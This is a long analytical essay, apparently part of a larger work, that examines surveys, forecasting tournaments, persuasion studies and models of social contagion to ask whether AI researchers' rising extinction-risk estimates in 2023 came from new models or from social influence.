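AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the results in more detail. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, got 2,052 replies, and removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10 per cent.

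The 50 per cent date for high-level machine intelligence moved another five years closer, to 2042. The date for automating every occupation was 2098, which narrowed the gap between the dates for the two wordings to 56 years. On the general extinction question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent until just over half the respondents say 10 or more, and then jump. In 2023, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and the one wording that passed half already had a median of 10. In 2024, with the wordings combined, the share was 51 per cent. A fairly small shift in opinion would be enough to double the median. The mean is a better guide here,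 and it suggests a slight increase in concern.

If that increase is real, it came more than a year after the letters. Most of the coverage of extinction had appeared by October 2023, and the typical researcher's estimate had not risen by then, so the press attention of that spring is not an obvious cause. Respondents in December 2024 had seen another year of better models. The response rate was also lower than in either earlier survey, which alone could account for a two-point difference.

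The share of researchers who wanted AI to go much slower rose from 5 per cent the year before to 9 per cent, but opinion on speed remained evenly split. Faster progress over the next five years would have made 34 per cent most optimistic, and slower progress another 34 per cent.

Portfolio published its article in October 2026, during another wave of public warnings from AI company staff. It argued that the wave was more than a media panic because a long record of expert uncertainty lay behind it. The survey is useful evidence on this point because its answers date from December 2024 and cannot have been a response to headlines from the autumn of 2026.

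### Who answers, and what they had read

None of these comparisons follows the same people over time. AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, and the field was growing quickly, so the 2023 respondents may include many who had not yet published in 2021. The shift from 2060 to 2047 could come from researchers changing their minds, from newcomers who forecast earlier dates, or from both.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), including people who had answered the 2016 survey. They believed they were the first to resurvey earlier respondents about AI forecasts. However, they changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, where AI Impacts had found 5 per cent. In 2022 AI Impacts asked a panel of its own past respondents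 the same questions they had answered before. Repeating this after GPT-4 would be the most direct way to tell whether forecasts changed because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered.

Most of the people invited did not respond, and it is unclear in which direction that biases the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can do, which would make the forecast dates earlier. Worried people may also be more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, which would raise the extinction figures. Grace and her colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. With similar response rates in 2022 and 2023, the comparison between those years would roughly hold if the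 same sorts of people declined both times, but that is hard to be sure of after a year of headlines about extinction.

Asking a fixed question on a fixed date also doesn't control for what respondents have been reading. By October 2023, all of them had lived through that spring's model releases, open letters and news coverage. The 13-year shift could have come from using GPT-4 or from reading that Hinton had shortened his own forecast.

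### Forecasters who argued with one another

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also took place just before ChatGPT's release, from June to October 2022. Its organisers wanted to know whether argument could bring people's differing estimates closer together. The tournament had 169 participants, who forecast the chances of disasters from causes including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Eighty-nine were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts, most of them in one of these dangers. Participants worked alone at first and then in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

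The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The two groups could read each other's reasons, so a lack of information or contact doesn't explain their disagreement.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 5 per cent from AI Impacts, whose question had no end date and included a permanent loss of human power. Some later reports do not distinguish the experts from the superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as near 3 per cent, which is the experts' figure, and does not mention the superforecasters.

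The organisers published the results in July 2023, about nine months after the last forecasts and six weeks after the extinction statement. None of the participants had used ChatGPT when they made their forecasts, though readers new to the subject could take the report as a judgment on that year's chatbots.

Superforecasters are not sceptical about every AI question. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when three groups expected an AI model to succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. That question is about ability, and a person can expect rapid progress while thinking extinction very unlikely.

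Metaculus is a website where people can post forecasts and revise them at any time, so its forecasts show when opinion changed more precisely than a yearly survey does. Its users moved their expected date for general AI years earlier in spring 2022, around the time of PaLM, and earlier again in early 2023, around the release of GPT-4. Published researchers had barely moved their dates by summer 2022, so forecasting enthusiasts seem to have reacted to PaLM when most of the profession did not. But Metaculus users can normally see the crowd's current forecast before they enter their own, so a sudden shift after a release may combine many separate judgements about the model with a good deal of copying.

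### Reading, listening and changing one's number

Two later studies tried to change people's views and measured those views before and after. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners could switch off, and the other saw future systems as agents that might resist control. The division resembles the one between LeCun and Hinton.

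Hinton's main argument, that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control, is called *instrumental convergence*. Sixty-three per cent of Field's respondents had never heard the term or knew nothing about it beyond the name. Those who knew such terms well were less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own (29 per cent against 41 for instrumental convergence). Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the link between familiarity and concern is weak, and concern may lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

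Respondents then read a short, randomly assigned passage: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Afterwards they rated the same nine statements again. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and the alarming passages did not clearly have more effect than the WIRED article. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

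Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he had written with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

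One question was the extinction question from AI Impacts, with an added instruction to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50 to 70. That exaggerates the change, for the same reason that the researchers' median exaggerated the change in 2024. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 respondents, 54 kept the same answer, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

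How much people moved depended on how much they already knew about the arguments.

| Knew the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

No AI company released a model during that hour, so the change in stated probabilities must have come from the arguments, the speaker or the setting. This makes it the closest thing to a test of how far a social occasion can change such estimates, but it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. Anonymity reduces that pressure but does not remove it, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The speaker, who aimed to persuade, was also one of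 the two authors.

The audience was also not typical. They had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50 per cent, ten times the AI researchers' figure from 2023. Before the event, 93 per cent of them agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. They answered again straight after the event, so the paper cannot show whether the increase lasted.

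The famous speakers of 2023 could still have been open to this sort of influence, even though none of the ten self-described experts in the table raised their estimate. Expertise in that table means having already heard the arguments about extinction, and Field found that many people who build AI have not. A senior researcher in 2023 could have known neural networks well and still been new to the arguments for worrying about them. Bengio had read Russell's book years earlier, but he says he did more of his reading about AI safety after he signed the pause letter.

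## Can the dates separate evidence from social influence?

At the Harvard event, some people's estimates rose within an hour although no model had changed, so talk alone can raise a person's p(doom). It is harder to establish whether that happened in 2023. Either new evidence or social influence could explain a cluster of statements in the spring, but the two explanations imply different things about who would speak first, how long people would wait and what reasons they would give.

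Social influence can also work in two ways that leave different traces. People may adopt an opinion from earlier speakers, as in an information cascade, or they may have held it for years and speak only once others have made it safe to do so.

### What each account predicts

| | The models alarmed people | People took their opinion from others | Worried people waited for cover |
|---|---|---|---|
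| Order | Statements follow the speaker's first use of a strong model | Statements follow other people's statements | Statements follow other people's statements |
| Lag | Runs from first use, so it varies with access | Short after a prominent statement | Short after a prominent statement, long after the worry began |
| Who moves first | People with the earliest access | People with strong private evidence | People with the least to lose |
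| Reasons given | What the models can do | Other people's judgement | Arguments older than the models |
| Anonymous surveys | Worry rises after the releases | Worry rises after the statements | Worry is already there and changes little |

Hendrycks and Christiano had early access, yet they spoke in March and April with everyone else rather than in the autumn of 2022. This counts against the evidence account, but OpenAI presumably expected its testers to keep quiet about an unannounced product, which would also explain their silence.

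Altman and Hassabis had better access to advanced AI models than any professor, yet they signed the May statement two months after hundreds of academics had signed the March letter. This order fits the idea that some people waited until others had made signing safer, since tenured professors risk little by signing. But the March letter's call for a pause on training more powerful models would also explain why the two executives didn't sign it.

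The reasons that Hinton and Bengio gave support the evidence account, as far as their memories can be trusted.

With enough cases, the shape of the curve would help too. *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* analysed when radio stations began to play 534 pop singles. Stations normally imitate one another, so the total number that have started playing a song grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few stations are left, forming an S-shaped curve. When a record company bribes stations, a practice called payola, the total rises fastest at the start and then levels off. The study checked this against songs with a documented history of payola.

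Suppose 100 researchers will eventually speak out. If an outside event prompts them, and about 18 per cent of those still silent speak each week, there are 18, 15 and 12 new speakers in the first three weeks. The share who have spoken by week *t* is then 1 − e^(−*at*), with *a* = 0.2. If they imitate one another instead, the share who have spoken, *F*, grows at a weekly rate of *b* × *F* × (1 − *F*), which depends on both how many have spoken and how many have not. Starting from two speakers with *b* = 1, there are 3, 8, 16 and 24 new speakers in the first four weeks.

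An S-curve can appear without any imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, give the example of a product whose price falls steadily while buyers differ in what they will pay. If most buyers' limits are near the middle, sales follow an S-curve even if no buyer notices another. Steadily improving models would produce the same curve among researchers who differed in how capable a model had to be to alarm them. The opposite shape would suggest an outside push, but that push could be a batch of emails asking for signatures rather than a model release. Nine people with numbers are also too few to draw a curve, and the March signature counts mix names the organisers had collected in advance with names that arrived later.

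### Copying and waiting

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the best-known model of cascades. A hypothetical example with AI researchers shows how the model works.

Suppose AI is either dangerous or safe, and both are equally likely at first. Each researcher tests a chatbot in private, and the test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. An alarming result is therefore 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.33, times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The researchers speak one after another, and each hears what the earlier ones said but not what their tests showed. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own test.

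Suppose people test in turn whether AI is dangerous, starting from even odds, and each result shifts the odds by a factor of 2.33. Anna gets an alarming result and says AI is dangerous. Ben does the same. Chloe's test is reassuring, but she can work out that Anna and Ben both had alarming results. She multiplies the odds by 2.33 twice for their results and divides by 2.33 once for her own. This leaves odds of 2.33 to 1 that AI is dangerous, a probability of 70 per cent, so she joins the warning despite her own result. David learns nothing from Chloe, because she would have said the same whatever her test had shown. He is therefore in the same position and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. A thousand warnings then contain the evidence of only two tests, which is worth odds of 5.4 to 1.

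Chloe's odds depend on how Ben breaks ties. If he would have tossed a coin after a reassuring test, his warning is weaker evidence for her and her odds fall to 1.31 to 1, but she still joins in.

Under the original rule, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 16 per cent of the time, which is 0.3² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²). If 100 researchers published their test results instead of their conclusions, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. So even someone interested only in whether AI is dangerous has reason to care how the signatures of 2023 came about.

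The model fits some people in 2023 better than others. The model's researchers hear conclusions without reasons, and each gets only one test. In 2023, readers could judge the reasoning in Bengio's long essay, and anyone could try ChatGPT repeatedly. Someone who had never used a strong AI model and saw only a list of eminent names was much closer to Chloe's position.

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, it should be easy to reverse. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a small amount of new public information can change the behaviour of a whole population. Hinton and Bengio have shown no such reversal. Hinton was quoted in 2024 as putting the risk above 50 per cent, and Bengio credited his own research when he became more optimistic in 2026. This makes a pure cascade less likely in their cases, though people who have issued public warnings may be slow to retract them for other reasons.

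The economist Timur Kuran calls the other process, in which people hide their real views under social pressure, *preference falsification*. In his account, each person has a threshold, the amount of public support a view must have before they will admit to sharing it. Suppose that among ten worried researchers, the first will speak alone, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will speak. If the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, only the first would speak and would seem eccentric, even though all ten held the same private opinions as before.

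Kuran's process produces a burst of statements that looks like a cascade, but the statements are stronger evidence because each reveals a judgement the speaker had already reached, even though the date of the statement depends entirely on other people. Marketing researchers separate similar processes when they study why customers buy what other customers buy. *Distinguishing among Mechanisms of Social Contagion in New Product Adoption* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Choi, 2011) separates learning about a product's benefits and risks from following norms of proper behaviour.

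Anonymous surveys are the best way to tell a cascade, in which people change their minds because others have spoken, from Kuran's process, in which people already hold a view but wait for cover before stating it. Researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, so Kuran's process is the more plausible explanation for the typical researcher, though not necessarily for the famous ones.

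A third kind of social influence arises when something becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as Van den Bulte and Lilien note of products such as the fax machine. Signing a statement is similar, because a list of 350 names may reach a prime minister while a list of three achieves little. A researcher with a settled view and no fear of stating it could therefore still sensibly wait for others to sign.

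### Counting the numbers against the calendar

A simple test is whether the probability statements of 2023 fall just after anchor events more often than they would by chance. Six of the seven anchor events happened that year: Bing, GPT-4, the pause letter, the Hinton story, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Each gets a 14-day window starting on the day of the event, except that the pause letter's window starts on 29 March, when the letter reached the press. The windows do not overlap, so they cover 84 of the year's 365 days, or 23 per cent.

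For seven of the nine speakers who gave numbers, the publication date is precise enough for most of the test. The dates for Shear ("mid-2023") and Buterin ("by November") are too vague. Each speaker counts once, on the date of their first published figure of the year.

| Speaker | Published | Within 14 days of an anchor event | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 6 March | No | Yes, Bing |
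| Alexander | Apparently 14 March | Yes, GPT-4 | Yes, GPT-4 |
| Christiano | 22 April | No | Yes, pause letter |
| Bengio | 14 July | No | No |
| Leike | August | No | No |
| Amodei | October | No | No |
| Khan | November | Depends on the day | Yes, the summit |

If statements were equally likely on every day of the year, about 1.6 of the seven (7 × 0.23) should fall in a 14-day window. One does, or two if Khan spoke in the first half of November. The binomial formula gives the probability of getting at least *k* hits from *n* independent statements when each has a chance *p*:

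P(at least *k*) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of [*n*! ÷ (*j*! (*n* − *j*)!)] × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

With *n* = 7 and *p* = 0.23, chance alone would produce at least one hit 84 per cent of the time and at least two hits 50 per cent of the time. The 2023 statements show no sign of clustering after the anchor events.

A 30-day window is perhaps fairer, since people need time to think, accept an invitation and wait for a podcast to come out. But GPT-4's window then runs to 12 April and the pause letter's begins on 29 March, so they share 15 days, and a number published on 5 April would count as a reaction to both. The Hinton and extinction-statement windows also share a day, 30 May. Altogether the windows cover 164 days, or 45 per cent of the year, so about 3.1 of the seven statements would be expected to fall inside them by chance. Four do, and at least four would by chance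 39 per cent of the time. With 60-day windows, every day from 7 February to 28 July would fall inside at least one window.

The four hits look even weaker individually. Alexander finished his essay before GPT-4 came out, so the only certain hit in the shorter test is a coincidence of publication timing. Aaronson was answering another blogger. Christiano repeated a range that was already circulating before GPT-4's release, and Khan answered an interviewer's question in a month that happened to include a summit. Using speaking dates instead wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody has published the day Christiano recorded his podcast, which may well have been within 14 days of the pause letter.

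However, finding no clustering in seven cases is only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose that half of all such statements were quick reactions to anchor events and the other half came at random. Each would have a 62 per cent chance of falling in a 14-day window. At least five of the seven would have to do so for a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. The test would therefore detect this strong effect only about 45 per cent of the time.

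The formula also assumes that the statements are independent, but Alexander's essay listed both Aaronson's figure and Christiano's. Any such link between statements leaves fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence. The formula also assumes that a speaker was as likely to give a number in January as in October, although podcast hosts had hardly begun to ask for one in January.

The choice of anchors is the worst problem, because a tester who can add or drop events after seeing the dates can get almost any answer. Anyone drawing up the list today knows which events people remember, and people remember some of them because famous people spoke out at the time. Two of the six anchors are open letters, which are themselves statements. If the list also included Altman's Senate testimony on 16 May, which was front-page news, the windows would cover 42 of the 43 days from 1 May to 12 June.

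### The mirror

Even a strong cluster of hundreds of separate statements would not show whether people had reacted to the models or to one another. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, a 2006 lecture by the economist Charles Manski, compares the difficulty to watching a person and a mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might cause the person's movement or reflect it, or both might respond to something else. However many movements the observer records, they can't tell which explanation is right without some knowledge of optics and of people.

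The lecture distinguishes two reasons why members of a group behave alike. In an *endogenous effect*, each member's behaviour depends on how common the behaviour is in the group. In a *correlated effect*, members behave alike because they are similar people or face similar circumstances. A shared cause, such as the release of GPT-4, produces a correlated effect.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper published in revised form in 1993, gives the mathematics and calls it the *reflection problem*. A simplified version needs one equation. Suppose a researcher's estimate of the risk rises by

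rise = *b* × (average rise among colleagues) + *g*

where *g* is the effect of the new model and *b* is the strength of social influence. If every colleague sees the same model and responds in the same way, each person's rise equals the average, and the equation gives an average rise of *g* ÷ (1 − *b*). Say a survey finds that everyone's estimate went up by 10 points.

| Social influence (*b*) | Effect of the model (*g*) | Average rise |
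|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 10 points |

In the first row, the model accounts for all of the change in researchers' views. In the last row, it accounts for a fifth of the change, and the researchers' influence on one another accounts for the rest. The survey results would be identical in each case, so a larger survey would not help distinguish them.

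Manski warns against assuming that the order in which people acted can separate evidence from social influence. To infer influence from a delay, a researcher has to know how long influence takes, and studies typically offer no evidence for the timing they assume. One scientist can persuade another in an afternoon phone call, or through a book that goes unread for a year. The problem was worse in 2023 because the recorded dates are mostly those of public events. The Future of Life Institute wrote to people before its letter was published, so its influence could have begun before then.

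Manski finds conditions under which the effects of evidence and social influence can be separated. People must differ in how much evidence they had, and that difference must be only moderately related to their social circle. If everyone in a circle got GPT-4 on the same day, the two effects could not be told apart. If access had nothing to do with circles, every circle would have the same average amount of evidence, leaving no differences between circles to study. OpenAI's outside testers come close to the middle case, since the company chose people from many fields, each with colleagues who had to wait until March. But no one has published a record of whom the testers talked to and what those people thought before and after.

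He also asks whether people can see the behaviour that is supposed to influence them, and notes that the research he surveyed never checked. The 2023 dates can help here by showing that a speaker had no public statement to follow.

### Doctors and an antibiotic

Sociologists made the corresponding mistake in a study of how doctors took up tetracycline, a new antibiotic. In the mid-1950s James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel asked doctors in four small Illinois cities whom they went to for advice and whom they discussed medicine with, and used prescription records to find when each began prescribing the drug. Doctors seemed to start when their colleagues did, and for decades the study was a leading example of social contagion.

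Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data on 121 doctors over 17 months, 105 of whom had adopted the drug by the end. They tried four measures of a doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed it. By each measure, the odds of starting the drug in a given month were two to three times as high for a doctor with the maximum exposure as for one with none.

Van den Bulte and Lilien then added advertising to the calculation. Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline in November 1953, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week, and its salesmen visited constantly. "We swamped them," one salesman recalled. To measure this effort, they counted advertising pages in three magazines that doctors read, and let the effect of old advertisements fade by a quarter each month. With Lederle's advertising included, the influence of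 colleagues was no longer statistically significant under any of the four measures. A version that left colleagues out fitted the data about as well.

The number of colleagues who had adopted the drug rose along with the amount of advertising, so anyone who measured only the number of colleagues would credit them with the effect of the advertising. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain, each because of the rain and not because of the others.

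They acknowledge two limits to their analysis. Their advertising data varied by month but not by doctor, so advertising may stand in for anything else that grew over the same months. They also treated hearing about the drug and deciding to use it as a single step, so the effect of advertising on the first might hide a modest influence of colleagues on the second. The doctors' answers suggest this is a real possibility. When asked what had first influenced them, 57 per cent of the doctors named salesmen and 7 per cent named colleagues. When asked for their last source of information before they adopted the drug, 5 per cent named salesmen and 28 per cent named colleagues.

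Other researchers have since disputed the conclusion, using the same data. Burt (1987), writing before either side of that dispute, concluded in *Social Contagion and Innovation* that contagion was not the dominant factor in tetracycline's spread. But contagion among doctors is sometimes real. Using data from Manhattan, *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found an effect of nearby doctors that remained after controlling for time, individual salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. It estimated that doctors' influence on one another adds about 11 per cent to the effect of marketing.

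In the spring of 2023, the numbers of people who had used ChatGPT, articles about it and eminent people who had spoken out all rose together. A study that related each new warning to the number of earlier ones would very probably find contagion, as the tetracycline study did, and would be open to the same objection. The remedy is to measure all the rising quantities and analyze them together, but seven or nine speakers are far too few for that.

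The tetracycline case also shows that a common cause need not be evidence. Lederle's campaign acted on each doctor separately, but through persuasion. Weiss-Blatt's account of 2023 resembles that campaign more than it resembles doctors copying each other. In Techdirt she writes that effective altruist funders have given half a billion dollars since 2014 to work on AI's existential risks, and argues that this money built a machine for spreading alarm. The funding doesn't explain the timing well by itself, because it began nine years before the statements. It may explain why organisations were ready to write letters once ChatGPT had given them an audience.

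### What the dates can rule out

Manski recommends that researchers begin with what the data show without further assumptions, even if the answer is a range instead of a single value, and only then ask what more they could conclude with each added assumption. On this approach, the 2023 dates set outer limits for a handful of people.

| Statement | What the dates rule out as its cause | What they leave open |
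|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith raises his estimate to more than 10 per cent, May 2022 | ChatGPT, GPT-4's release and everything in 2023 | PaLM, announced the month before; colleagues' arguments |
| Christiano's 10–20 per cent, in circulation by 13 March 2023 | GPT-4's public release, both published letters, the Hinton story | His organisation's private tests of GPT-4 |
| Alexander's 33 per cent, dated 13 March | The same | Bing, and the debate he was taking part in |
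| Hinton's shorter forecast, broadcast 25 March | The published pause letter | ChatGPT, Bing and private conversations; GPT-4's release, unless he recorded it on 1 March |
| Bengio signs the pause letter, 29 March | News of Hinton's resignation | ChatGPT, GPT-4, and everyone he talked to while advising on the draft |

The causes in the middle column are mostly social, but none of these five people got their view from the two letters as published or from the news that Hinton had left Google. That counts against the simplest social explanation, in which sensational press coverage in the spring gave eminent people the idea.

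The finding that the earliest speakers were not following famous statements counts for less against subtler versions of the social influence account. The cascade model also predicts it, because the first people in a chain of influence act on their own evidence, as Anna and Ben did. The cases that would distinguish the accounts come in May and afterwards, when everyone had both used the models and read the warnings. The dates therefore rule out almost no explanation for Altman's signature, Bengio's 20 per cent estimate or Hofstadter's podcast.

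Dates are also silent about private contact, such as Hinton's regular conversations with Sutskever.

### Documents that would decide more

*Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) argues that data on what people did will usually fit many different processes of social influence, as well as no influence at all. Manski urges researchers to run experiments and to ask people carefully about what influenced them. It is too late to run an experiment on the spring of 2023, but better records of that period probably exist.

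Dated drafts of the pause letter would be the easiest evidence to check, and would show whether the campaign began before GPT-4 came out. Early versions of the extinction statement would show whether its organisers proposed it before or after Hinton left Google.

The requests for signatures would be better evidence. A survey like the one by Struckman and Kupiec could ask each signatory to forward the original invitation, with its date and any names it mentioned, and their reply, so that the answers didn't depend on memory. These records might also allow something close to an experiment. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers signed the extinction statement when they received it before Hinton's name was on it, and 50 of 100 similar researchers signed when they received it afterwards. The difference of 20 points would be a fair estimate of the effect of his name. This would work only if the organisers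 had approached people in some arbitrary order, such as alphabetically, because eminent people approached first would not be comparable with the rest. The comparison would also need the refusals, which only the organisers have.

Private messages could show when people became worried. If a researcher had emailed a friend in December 2022 to say that ChatGPT was keeping her awake, the email would be better evidence than an interview the following May, because she would have written it before the 2023 statements could shape her account. If she was replying to her friend, the exchange might also show what prompted the worry. But people would choose which messages to release, and few would release one in which they asked what others were signing.

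For the profession as a whole, repeated polls of the same people would help most. They would distinguish people changing their minds from a change in who responds, and they would detect smaller shifts than surveys with a new sample each time. For example, assume that answers to a question about extinction have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, and that one person's answers in two successive months have a correlation of 0.8. If each poll has 300 people, the standard error of the change between months is about 2 points with different samples and 0.9 with the same sample. Polls with new samples could therefore detect a rise of about 4 points, while polls of the same people could detect a rise of less than 2.

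Nobody appears to have run a monthly poll from autumn 2022 to summer 2023 that asked respondents about AI risk, when they first used GPT-4 and whether they had heard of the pause letter. Such a poll could have helped separate evidence from social influence by comparing how views changed among people who had used the model but not heard of the letter with how they changed among people who had only heard of the letter.
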